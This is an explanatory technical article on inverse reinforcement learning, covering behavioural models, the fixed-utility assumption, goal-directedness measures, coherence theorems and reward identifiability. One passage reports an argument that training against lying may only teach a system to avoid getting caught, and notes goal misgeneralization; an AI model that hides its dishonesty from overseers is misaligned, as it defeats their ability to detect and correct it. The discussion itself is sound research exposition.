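# Whether inverse reinforcement learning's fixed-utility assumption fits learned agents

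## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and what it assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine-learning methods for inferring what an agent, such as a driver, a foraging bee or a computer program, wants from what it does. From a record of the agent's behaviour, an IRL method produces a reward function, a rule that scores each step the agent takes, under which the behaviour is a sensible way to earn a high total score. The standard methods assume that one unchanging utility function lies behind everything the agent did. Researchers first made this assumption with people and animals in mind, but they now also apply IRL to learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training a neural network rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is an open question whether learned agents have such a utility function.

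### From rewards to behaviour and back

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. The problem is usually set up as a Markov decision process. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with the kitchen one step to its left and the workshop two steps to its right, and the run ends when it enters either room. The robot's position is the *state*, and moving left and moving right are the *actions*. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after an action. Here every move succeeds, though on a slippery floor one step in ten might fail. The *reward* is 4 for entering the kitchen, 5 for entering the workshop and 0 for any other step. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. A *policy* π is the agent's rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each state.

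The agent's aim is a high discounted total,

$$U = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

and in IRL this sum plays the part of the utility function, which scores whole histories. With γ at 0.9, going left is worth 4 and going right is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the best policy goes right. With γ at 0.7 the workshop is worth only 3.5 from where the robot stands, and the best policy goes left.

An observer who knows the corridor and the discount factor of 0.9, but not the two rewards, sees the robot go right. If the robot always takes the best action, then 0.9 times the workshop's reward must be at least the kitchen's reward. The observer can't infer anything more from this trip about how the rooms compare. Workshop and kitchen rewards of 5 and 4 satisfy the condition, but so do 500 and 1, or 0 and 0.

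Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, first posed this inverse problem. The paper's references range from operant conditioning in robots to the economist Thomas Sargent's estimates of firms' demand for labour, which suggests where the idea came from. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalised the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They treated both the case where the observer knows the whole policy and the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded runs. They also recognised that a large set of reward functions fits any given policy. To choose among them, they proposed the heuristic of picking one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies, though this adds no evidence about which reward function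 is the true one.

### Three ingredients

Every IRL inference combines a utility function, a set of beliefs about the world, and a behavioural model, which is the assumed rule that turns utility and beliefs into a policy. An observer, like the one in the corridor, sees only behaviour and has to supply or estimate all three.

Beliefs matter because agents act on what they believe about the world. If the robot's map wrongly marks the kitchen door as locked, we can't tell from its trip to the workshop how it ranks the two rooms. The classical methods, as Arora and Doshi (2018) describe them in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the environment and the agent's dynamics as known, which amounts to assuming that the agent and the observer both have the same correct model of the environment. Some later work drops this assumption. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable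 Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) estimates an agent's beliefs together with its rewards, using simulated agents that chase fireflies in a virtual-reality task from neuroscience. The method still assumes that the agents know the basic structure of the task and may be wrong only about its parameters.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that most current algorithms use one of three behavioural models, all of which start from the value of an action. This value, Q\*(s, a), is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. In the corridor, Q\* is 4 for left and 4.5 for right.

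The *optimal* model allows only the best actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ Q^*(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a').$$

Under this model a single step to the left would refute the rewards of 4 and 5.

*Boltzmann rationality* tolerates mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}.$$

The parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, its probability of picking the better action approaches 1. The corridor robot goes right 62% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 4.

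The *maximum causal entropy* model changes what the agent is maximising. It adds a bonus for randomness at each step:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\Big)\right],$$

where H, the entropy, is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its choices, and α sets how much that counts. The policy that maximises J has the same exponential form as before,

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\right),$$

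but with a "soft" value in place of Q\*:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\right)\right].$$

"Causal" means that the entropy at each step depends only on what the agent knows by then, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. This makes causal entropy the right version for environments that involve chance.

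The two noisy models differ in whether the agent accounts for its own future errors. A Boltzmann-rational agent errs now but values its options as if it would never err again, while in the entropy model those values include the effect of later randomness. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections. A traveller who expects to make occasional mistakes has reason to take the direct train. In the corridor the difference is tiny. The robot goes right 88.3% of the time under the entropy model with α at 1/4, and 88.1% under Boltzmann rationality with β at 4, because the extra square on the way to the workshop leaves one more choice open.

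All three models also assume that the agent acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows what can go wrong when that is false, using an example in which a person makes two office supplies and a watching robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Acting alone, the person would make two paperclips. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that the person values paperclips more than staples, and may well make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person, when the mixed batch was worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.04 but gives the robot better guidance. However, a robot that assumes the person is acting optimally in isolation would wrongly infer that the person values the two items exactly equally.

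### One inference, worked through

Suppose an agent faces the same choice between A and B a hundred times and picks A 88 times. The choice ends the matter, so the value of each option is just its reward. Boltzmann rationality then gives

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \exp\left(\beta\,(R_A - R_B)\right),$$

and the observed odds are 88 to 12. Taking logarithms, β(R_A − R_B) = ln(88/12) ≈ 1.99, or about 2. A hundred choices leave some sampling error, roughly 1.4 to 2.6 at the usual 95% level.

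The data determine only the product of β and the reward difference. A reward difference of 2 with β at 1 fits as well as a difference of 0.5 with β at 4, or 20 with β at 0.1. The same choices could therefore come from an agent that strongly prefers A but chooses carelessly, or from one that slightly prefers A and chooses carefully. Analysts usually set β to 1 by convention and report rewards on that scale.

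Under the optimal model, the same hundred choices imply no preference instead of a clear one. An optimal agent picks both options only if they are equally good, so the 88 to 12 split implies that R_A equals R_B. For a one-step choice like this, the maximum causal entropy model agrees with Boltzmann rationality, with α equal to 1/β.

### What "fixed" means

The fixed-utility assumption enters when a method pools many choices. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), who gave IRL a Bayesian form, combine prior knowledge about rewards with the evidence of the agent's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. In outline, for actions a₁ to aₙ in states s₁ to sₙ,

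$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

The same R appears in every factor, so the agent's first and last choices are assumed to come from one function. That function is also assumed to hold across situations, so what the agent does in the kitchen is evidence about what it would want in the workshop. Rewording the options or listing them in another order should not change their scores either.

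An agent with a fixed utility function can still change its behaviour. An animal that eats and then stops eating may have had the same utility function throughout, because its hunger is part of the state and the state changed. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formalism, the "static reward parameters" are set once, before the first move, while the world keeps changing. But this approach works only if the state contains everything relevant to utility. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a step-by-step reward cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise unless the state records that the agent made one. The meaning of the fixed-utility assumption therefore depends on how much an analyst may include in the state.

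If the agent in the hundred-choice example picked A 49 times in the first fifty choices and 39 times in the last fifty, one steady preference would rarely produce a gap that large by chance. The two halves give separate estimates of 3.9 and 1.3, so the pooled estimate of 2 describes neither. This difference does not show that the utility changed, because the agent may instead have come to believe something new about B or become careless, with β falling to a third of its earlier value.

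The fixed-utility assumption is at best an idealisation for humans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes the answer, among people's systematic departures from rational choice. They also describe preferences that adapt to what is available, shift as people learn, or change on purpose, as when someone practises an art form to appreciate it better. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls the assumption of static preferences unrealistic and shows that methods built on it may reward AI systems for changing what their users want. This evidence doesn't settle whether the assumption fits learned agents, whose preferences might be more stable than people's or much less stable.

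### Imitating an agent, or learning what it wants

How much a wrong reward function matters depends on its use. Engineers often want only a machine that does what the expert does, and the simplest way to get one is behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's action in each state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with IRL for a robot that has to cross a city quickly. In this example, IRL looks for the features that make the expert's trips good, which carry over better than the individual turns. Arora and Doshi trace the argument to Russell. A slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies.

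In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their imitator performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. They treat reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from other cars. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals, so an imitator that matches the expert's totals achieves the same value whatever the weights are.

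Skalse and Abate distinguish using IRL to imitate an agent from using it to understand the agent's motives, where the inferred reward has to be right. Learning what someone wants is also different from coming to want it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a household robot should learn that its owner wants coffee in the morning without coming to want coffee itself. Studying the goals of learned agents means trying to understand their motives, and good imitation is weak evidence that the inferred reward is right. A fitted reward function might predict a network's next thousand choices and still be wrong about its first choice in an unfamiliar setting.

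### From bees to neural networks

Ng and Russell hoped to find the reward that a "natural system" optimises, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples. Nobody can observe a bee's reward function directly, so the obvious approach was to infer it from behaviour. With an artificial agent, this inference may seem unnecessary because somebody chose the training reward.

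In practice that reward is often obscure too. Developers tune many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict their verdicts, and its predictions serve as the reward. The reward is therefore a large network that no one can simply read. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, give this opacity as their reason for applying IRL to tuned language models, with the model itself as the "expert". Text generation fits IRL's formal setup easily. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and appending that token as the transition, which leaves only the reward unknown. But *IR$^3$* (2026) reports that researchers have made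 only limited use of IRL to audit models after tuning.

With trained networks, unlike bees, an experimenter can choose the training reward and later compare it with the inferred one. But the network may end up with a goal that differs from the training reward. Training adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This does not require the network to contain a copy of the reward function, and two goals that recommend the same actions in every training episode earn the same scores. The essay *Reward Function Design* observes that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, and argues that an AI system would end up motivated only to avoid getting caught. That claim is not an experimental result, but experimenters have trained game-playing agents that pursue something other than the rewarded goal in new levels, a failure known as goal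 misgeneralization. So a difference between the inferred reward function and the training reward does not by itself show whether the inference failed or the network learned something else.

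## When the fixed-utility assumption says anything testable

Finding a reward function that fits a network's behaviour is evidence of a fixed utility function only if the search could have failed, and it can't fail if the analyst may use any reward function.

### Rewards that fit any policy

The simplest such reward is zero for every step. Every policy then earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that the zero reward therefore solves every IRL problem. The optimal model lets an agent break ties in any way, but the maximum causal entropy model is stricter. Under that model, in an endless task with the same actions in every state, a zero reward fits only an agent that picks all actions equally often.

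But a different reward fits the other policies. Take any Markov policy π, meaning one that depends only on the current state, and suppose it gives every action some probability. Set α to 1 and let the reward be R(s, a) = log π(a|s). Write V(s) for the soft value of a state, which is log Σ exp(Q^soft(s, a)), and guess that it is zero everywhere. Then

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] = \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

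$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp\left(\log \pi(a \mid s)\right) = \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \log 1 = 0,$$

$$\pi^{\text{optimal}}(a \mid s) = \exp\left(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V(s)\right) = \pi(a \mid s).$$

The second line confirms the guess, and the solution is unique because γ is below 1. The policy is therefore exactly optimal for a reward that we derived from the policy.

More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for any choice of values V(s), some reward yields the policy. For other settings of α, the reward becomes α log π(a|s), as in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For Boltzmann rationality, a similar method is to subtract the log-probability of the most likely action in each state from that of every action, so that the most likely action scores zero, and then divide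 by β.

Suppose the corridor robot goes right 88% of the time from its starting square. Its log-policy reward there is just the natural log of each action's probability, −0.13 for going right and −2.12 for going left. Neither number depends on the kitchen or the workshop, and every state has a soft value of zero, so future states don't affect the robot's choice. Policies that depend on the past are no harder to fit, because the analyst can treat the whole history as the state. A fixed utility function would then fit even an agent whose preferences reversed every Tuesday.

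### What gives the assumption content

The log-policy reward makes one prediction, that the agent will behave the same way however the effects of its actions change, because the derivation never used the transition function. If someone crosses the robot's motor wires so that the command "right" moves it left, the reward predicts that the robot will still choose "right" 88% of the time. A robot trying to reach the workshop would switch to "left" if it knew about the wires. The log-policy reward is undefined for squares where nobody has watched the robot.

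Cao and colleagues want to identify the real reward because of Robert Lucas's critique of econometric models. Lucas argued that people re-optimise when the rules change, so a pattern that fitted their old behaviour stops holding. The fixed-utility assumption becomes testable when the analyst restricts the utility function in advance, for instance to a simple function or one over a few features, or uses a utility fitted in some situations to predict behaviour in others. In practice, testing predictions also requires restricting the function, because an unrestricted function fitted to old situations gives no predictions for new ones.

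Suppose an agent can have tea or coffee in any room. It takes tea nine times in ten in the library and coffee nine times in ten in the garage. A utility over drinks fitted only to the library predicts the same preference for tea everywhere, which is wrong in the garage. If we fit it to both rooms, it predicts an even split, which is wrong in both. A utility over drink *and* room fits perfectly. Under Boltzmann rationality with β at 1, tea scores about 2.2 more than coffee in the library and 2.2 less in the garage. The utility over drinks still makes a testable prediction about a third room, although it failed to fit the first two. The utility over drink and room needs a separate number for each room, so it can't predict what the agent will choose in a third room until someone has watched the agent there.

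A utility over drink and noise might do better than one over drink alone. If the agent likes tea in quiet places and coffee in loud ones, two numbers are enough to fit its choices in the library and the garage, and they also predict its choice in a quiet conservatory. But the two rooms also differ in temperature and smell, and either would fit those choices as well as noise does, so the noise explanation has to be tested in the conservatory. Utility can legitimately depend on context, but each extra feature must help predict choices that the analyst didn't use to fit it. This agent violates the fixed-utility assumption for utilities over drinks, but may satisfy it for utilities over drinks and noise.

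### The as-if view

If prediction is the test, an agent can have a utility function without storing a table of rewards. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took this view of minds in general. An observer who adopts what Dennett calls the *intentional stance* towards a system treats it as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People do this when they play against a strong chess program, because looking for the best move predicts what the program will do much better than tracing its circuits. For Dennett, any system that this strategy predicts well really does have beliefs and desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies the idea to AI, and recommends asking how far it makes sense to treat a system as an agent instead of debating whether it "is an agent".

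In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) formalise the stance by pairing a system's policy with an imagined environment in which a success event may occur at any step. If the policy maximises the chance of at least one success in that environment, an observer may attribute the matching goal and beliefs to the system. The imagined environment represents what the system believes, so beliefs and goal vary together. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system qualifies for at least one such attribution, though the goal may be trivial, and that most systems qualify for many. They regard this as a strength because, on their view, the stance is an observer's choice. For anyone who wants to know which goal a particular network has, this is the triviality problem again, with the beliefs now free to vary as well.

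A yes-or-no test that every system passes cannot distinguish between them, so some researchers measure how well a utility function predicts behaviour.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In its running example, a mouse in the middle of a grid sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The candidate utility function is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

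1. For every average utility the mouse could achieve, from −1 to 1, find the most random policy that achieves it. For a single choice these are the Boltzmann policies, one for each value of β. Including all of them means that a clumsy mouse can still count as pursuing cheese.
2. Find the policy in this set that best predicts what the mouse does, as measured by the average log-probability it gives to the mouse's moves. The winner has β = ln 2 and also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Its score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
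3. Subtract the score of a coin toss, which is ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is 0.19.

In longer tasks the soft-optimal policies of the maximum causal entropy model take the place of the Boltzmann policies, and the definition becomes

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi^{\text{soft}}_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right],$$

where |A| is the number of available actions. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one two-way choice, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The maximum rises with the number of decisions, because a longer task can supply more evidence. Doubling every utility changes nothing, since the best β simply halves, so MEG doesn't need to separate β from the scale of the rewards.

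Because the search over β includes negative values, a policy that minimises a utility function scores as highly as one that maximises it. A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 on the utility function that rewards getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the ground that MEG measures how unlikely the agent's performance is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely as consistent success. They also suggest making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a signed measure that compares an agent's performance on a task with what the agent could achieve by using its capabilities fully. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means random performance, and a negative score means worse than random. The sign matters a great deal for IRL because, without it,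 an agent that seeks an outcome and one that avoids it can get the same score.

When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score over a class of candidate functions. If the class is every function of whether the mouse gets the cheese, then up to scale and shift there are only three, which rank getting the cheese above, below or equal to not getting it. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its weights and β together. This search can miss the highest score, so it gives only a lower bound on MEG.

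Whether the score is informative depends on the class of utility functions. If the class is rich enough and utility can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer utilities over other variables, such as the states the agent reaches, and warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. In 2018, Orseau and colleagues instead penalised complicated utility functions, using a Bayesian form of IRL to judge whether a system is better described as an agent or as a device.

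MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. When they made good policies act at random more often, MEG fell towards zero, whether they supplied the true reward or searched for a utility. They then increased the number of goal squares from one to as many as four and scored the best policy for each version. MEG for the true reward fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. MEG with an unknown utility stayed higher, because the best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted the policy better than the true reward did, even though the policy was optimal for the true reward.

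MEG also cannot reliably distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, MEG must score it as at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's. MEG also covers only the situations a policy actually reaches, so two policies that differ only in their first move may get very different scores because they spend their time in different parts of the environment.

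Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that a measure like this captures only how well a formal model fits a system. A mouse walking towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. If a second mouse is competing for the cheese, the first might step away as a bluff, which a model that treats the rest of the world as chance can't capture. Their conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively seems too strong, because once an analyst has fixed the variables and the class of utilities, the score is a fact about the policy in that environment. But the objection does show how much depends on the analyst's choices.

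Better experiments could remove some of this freedom. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an observer who can design new environments could in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour if the observer sees everything relevant and the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly. The paper describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for language model agents.

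### Coherence theorems

Some writers argue that capable agents will have a utility function whether or not an observer finds it useful to posit one. Their starting point is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between gambles. An agent acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
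- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third does not change which one it prefers.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixtures of X and Z are better than Y and others are worse.

Leonard Savage's theorem is similar, but it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given.

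The usual argument for applying these theorems to AI is about exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three trades it holds the fruit it started with and is three pennies poorer. The argument is that a sufficiently capable agent would not let this happen, so its preferences will fit a utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the more moderate claim that such losses push agents, and the processes that create them, towards maximising utility.

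The main reply is that the theorems assume the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes agents that satisfy the four conditions and does not concern exploitation. *there are no coherence theorems* reviews the commonly cited results and finds none proving that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk a strategy that is worse by the agent's own standards. The complete class theorem concerns such strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. A follow-up, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the general claim precisely and proves it false.

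Completeness is the easiest axiom to doubt. *There are no coherence theorems* gives the example of an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has a gap in its preferences, and no utility function can represent them. An adversary might try to take the dollar by offering the album in exchange for the egg and dollar, and then the egg alone in exchange for the album. The agent can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it knows which trades are coming, can plan ahead, and has transitive strict preferences, this rule never requires it to act against its preferences.

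In principle, such a gap would show up in choice data. Suppose an agent always takes the egg with a dollar over the egg alone, but splits its choices evenly between the album and either version of the egg. Under Boltzmann rationality, the even splits imply that all three options have the same score, which contradicts the agent always taking the extra dollar.

The theorems also do not show that training produces agents that satisfy the axioms. If trading in circles lowers reward during training, training will tend to remove it, so there is good reason to expect some coherence from agents whose training rewards outcomes. But this is an empirical claim about training, and an inconsistency that never lowered the agent's reward could survive. The force Grace describes is therefore most plausible where training penalizes the inconsistency. Coherence also means little if utilities can be defined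 over whole histories, since the fruit trader might simply prefer histories with a lot of trading.

### How a learned agent could violate the assumption

Once an analyst limits utilities to outcomes and a few features of the situation, a learned agent could violate the assumption in several ways.

A learned agent's goals could vary with context. A network might pursue different goals in familiar and unfamiliar surroundings, or a language model might choose differently when the wording changes but the outcomes don't. A utility function fitted in one setting would then predict the agent's choices well there and badly in the other. One function may still cover both settings if a simple feature such as noise accounts for the difference, but if the function needs a separate entry for every new setting, the agent has a list of local goals.

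The agent's goals could also drift, perhaps after further training or late in a long task, so that it makes different choices in the same situation at different times. Including the time in the state would make the choices fit again, but only by giving each moment its own utility function, so the function for one moment would no longer predict later choices. As in the hundred-choice example, new beliefs or carelessness could produce the same change in behavior.

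The agent may also have no goal that organises its choices. A network could consist of habits triggered by surface cues and might still be easy to predict. An agent that always picks the first option on a list is perfectly predictable, but no utility over the options explains its choices, because reversing the list changes what it picks. The sign of such an agent is low held-out accuracy, meaning that fitted utilities poorly predict choices the analyst left out of the fitting. Low accuracy can also mean that the analyst chose the wrong features.

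Language models can also answer questions about what they prefer, and their stated preferences might fit a utility function well without guiding their actions. A model might choose tea over coffee in every survey question but order coffee when it controls a shopping account. A utility function fitted to its answers would predict its other answers accurately but mispredict its orders.

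## Which reward functions the same behaviour cannot tell apart

Even if an agent has one fixed utility function, an analyst who knows its environment, discount factor and decision rule could not identify its reward function from unlimited observations of its behaviour. Some differences between reward functions never affect what the agent does, so behaviour can only narrow the candidates to a set. Researchers call this partial identifiability. How much it matters depends on what the analyst wants the reward function for.

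### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Skalse and Abate describe the set by the changes that turn one reward function in it into another. The reward R(s, a, s') can depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s'.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. An agent that always takes the best action behaves the same whether the kitchen and workshop are worth 4 and 5 or 40 and 50.

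*Potential shaping* gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the rewards to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Take an agent that starts at A and can move to B and then to a goal, where the run ends. The discount factor is 0.9, the move to B earns 0 and the move to the goal earns 1. Now let the potential be 10 at B and 0 elsewhere:

$$A \to B:\ 0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9, \qquad B \to \text{goal}:\ 1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -9.$$

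The return from A was 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and is now 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9. But anyone reading the new rewards would think the agent likes B and dislikes the goal.

Such an agent still does better to go on to the goal than to stop at B. Waiting at B for a step used to earn 0 and now earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so waiting forever adds up to −10. Going on to the goal earns −9, which is better by 1, as it was before. In general, the potentials cancel along any path, and the total for every history that starts in state s falls by Φ(s). Every action available in that state loses the same amount, so the agent's choice stays the same. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward is a special case of this. With a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to the reward at each step.

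*Redistribution over successor states* applies when an action can lead to more than one next state, because only the average reward then affects the agent's choice. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that "right" works nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The reward might be 0 for both outcomes, or 1 for moving and −9 for slipping. The average is 0 either way, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, so we can't tell from the robot's behaviour whether slipping is penalised. A transition that never happens can have any reward without changing the behaviour.

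### What each behavioural model leaves open

Ng and Russell had already described the candidates for an agent that always acts optimally and whose reward depends only on the state. A policy π is optimal for a reward vector R exactly when, for every action a,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0,$$

where P_π and P_a are the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the long-run value of each state. The condition therefore means that the policy leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

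Cao and colleagues did the same for the maximum causal entropy model, with rewards that depend on the state and the action. For a policy π that gives every action some probability, the candidates are

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where T gives the transition probabilities and the analyst may choose any numbers V(s). Setting them all to zero gives the log-policy reward from the previous section. A count shows why one number per state remains free. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 rewards to find, but the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers.

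Skalse and Abate cover all three standard behavioural models and allow the reward to depend on the next state. The table shows what remains undetermined about the reward when the analyst knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the noise parameter.

| Behavioural model | Scale | Potential shaping | Redistribution | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined | any change that keeps the same actions best |
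| Boltzmann rationality, β known | determined | undetermined | undetermined | nothing |
| Maximum causal entropy, α known | determined | undetermined | undetermined | nothing |

The optimal model leaves the reward function far more ambiguous than any other model does. An analyst can assign any value to each state and then choose any rewards under which the best actions achieve that value and the others fall short of it by any amount.

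A noisy agent's behaviour reveals more about its rewards, because how often it makes a mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses. With β at 4, the corridor robot goes right 88% of the time. If every reward doubled, it would go right 98% of the time, so its behaviour depends on the scale of the rewards. However, as in the hundred-choice example, an analyst can infer that scale only if they know β.

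### Using the reward where the agent was observed

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. So if the agent is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, every reward function consistent with its behaviour ranks all policies as the true reward does. An engineer could train a new agent on any of them as well as on the true reward, provided the environment and discount factor stay the same.

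If an optimal agent uses every action that is tied for best, all the reward functions that fit its behaviour have the same best policies, but they may rank the other policies differently. For example, if a robot can choose among three rooms and always picks the same one, an observer can't tell which of the other two has the higher reward. If the agent always breaks a tie the same way, the observer can't see that there was a tie, so the reward functions that fit may have different best policies too.

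This ambiguity is harmless for choosing policies, but it still matters to someone who wants to read the agent's motives from the numbers. Before comparing two reward functions, an analyst can put both into a standard form. One of Skalse and Abate's methods picks any reference policy, computes the value V^π(s) of following it from each state, and replaces each reward with

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right].$$

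In the chain, let the reference policy be to keep moving towards the goal. B is then worth 1 under the original rewards and −9 under the shaped ones. Waiting a step at B becomes 0 − 1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 under the original rewards and −1 + 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = −0.1 under the shaped ones. Under both, moving on becomes 0 and waiting at A becomes −0.09. The agent no longer appears to value B for itself, and the remaining numbers measure only how much return each delay loses. An observer can infer those losses from behaviour in this environment, but not whether the agent values the goal or the states along the way.

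### Using it in a changed environment

If the slippery floor dries out, the robot never slips. Rewards of 1 for moving and −9 for slipping now give it 1 for every step to the right, while rewards of 0 for both still give it nothing. The two reward functions may therefore predict different behaviour, though they predicted the same behaviour when the floor was slippery.

Even a tiny change in how often the robot slips can be enough. Rewards of 1,000 for moving and −9,000 for slipping also average 0 when the robot slips 10% of the time, but they average −100 when it slips 11% of the time.

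Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If the new transition function differs from the old one, even in a single state, some rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly lead to the wrong policies in the new environment. They use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when the rankings are exactly reversed. Whatever policy the analyst observed, the largest distance between reward functions that fit it is 1 in the new environment.

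The same is true if the discount factor changes, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes. In the chain, suppose a new agent is trained on the shaped rewards with a discount factor of 0.88 instead of 0.9. Waiting at B forever adds up to −1/0.12, or about −8.3, which is more than the −9 for going on to the goal. The new agent therefore stays at B forever, while an agent with the original rewards would still go to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.89, the new agent would stay at B if the potential were 12, but not if it were 10.

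Ng, Harada and Russell, who introduced potential shaping in 1999, proved that it preserves the optimal policies under any transition function, so shaping alone would cause no problem if the dynamics changed. Redistribution is a problem even when the reward is written as R(s, a), because the last term in Cao and colleagues' formula is an average over the old transition probabilities and no longer cancels when those probabilities change.

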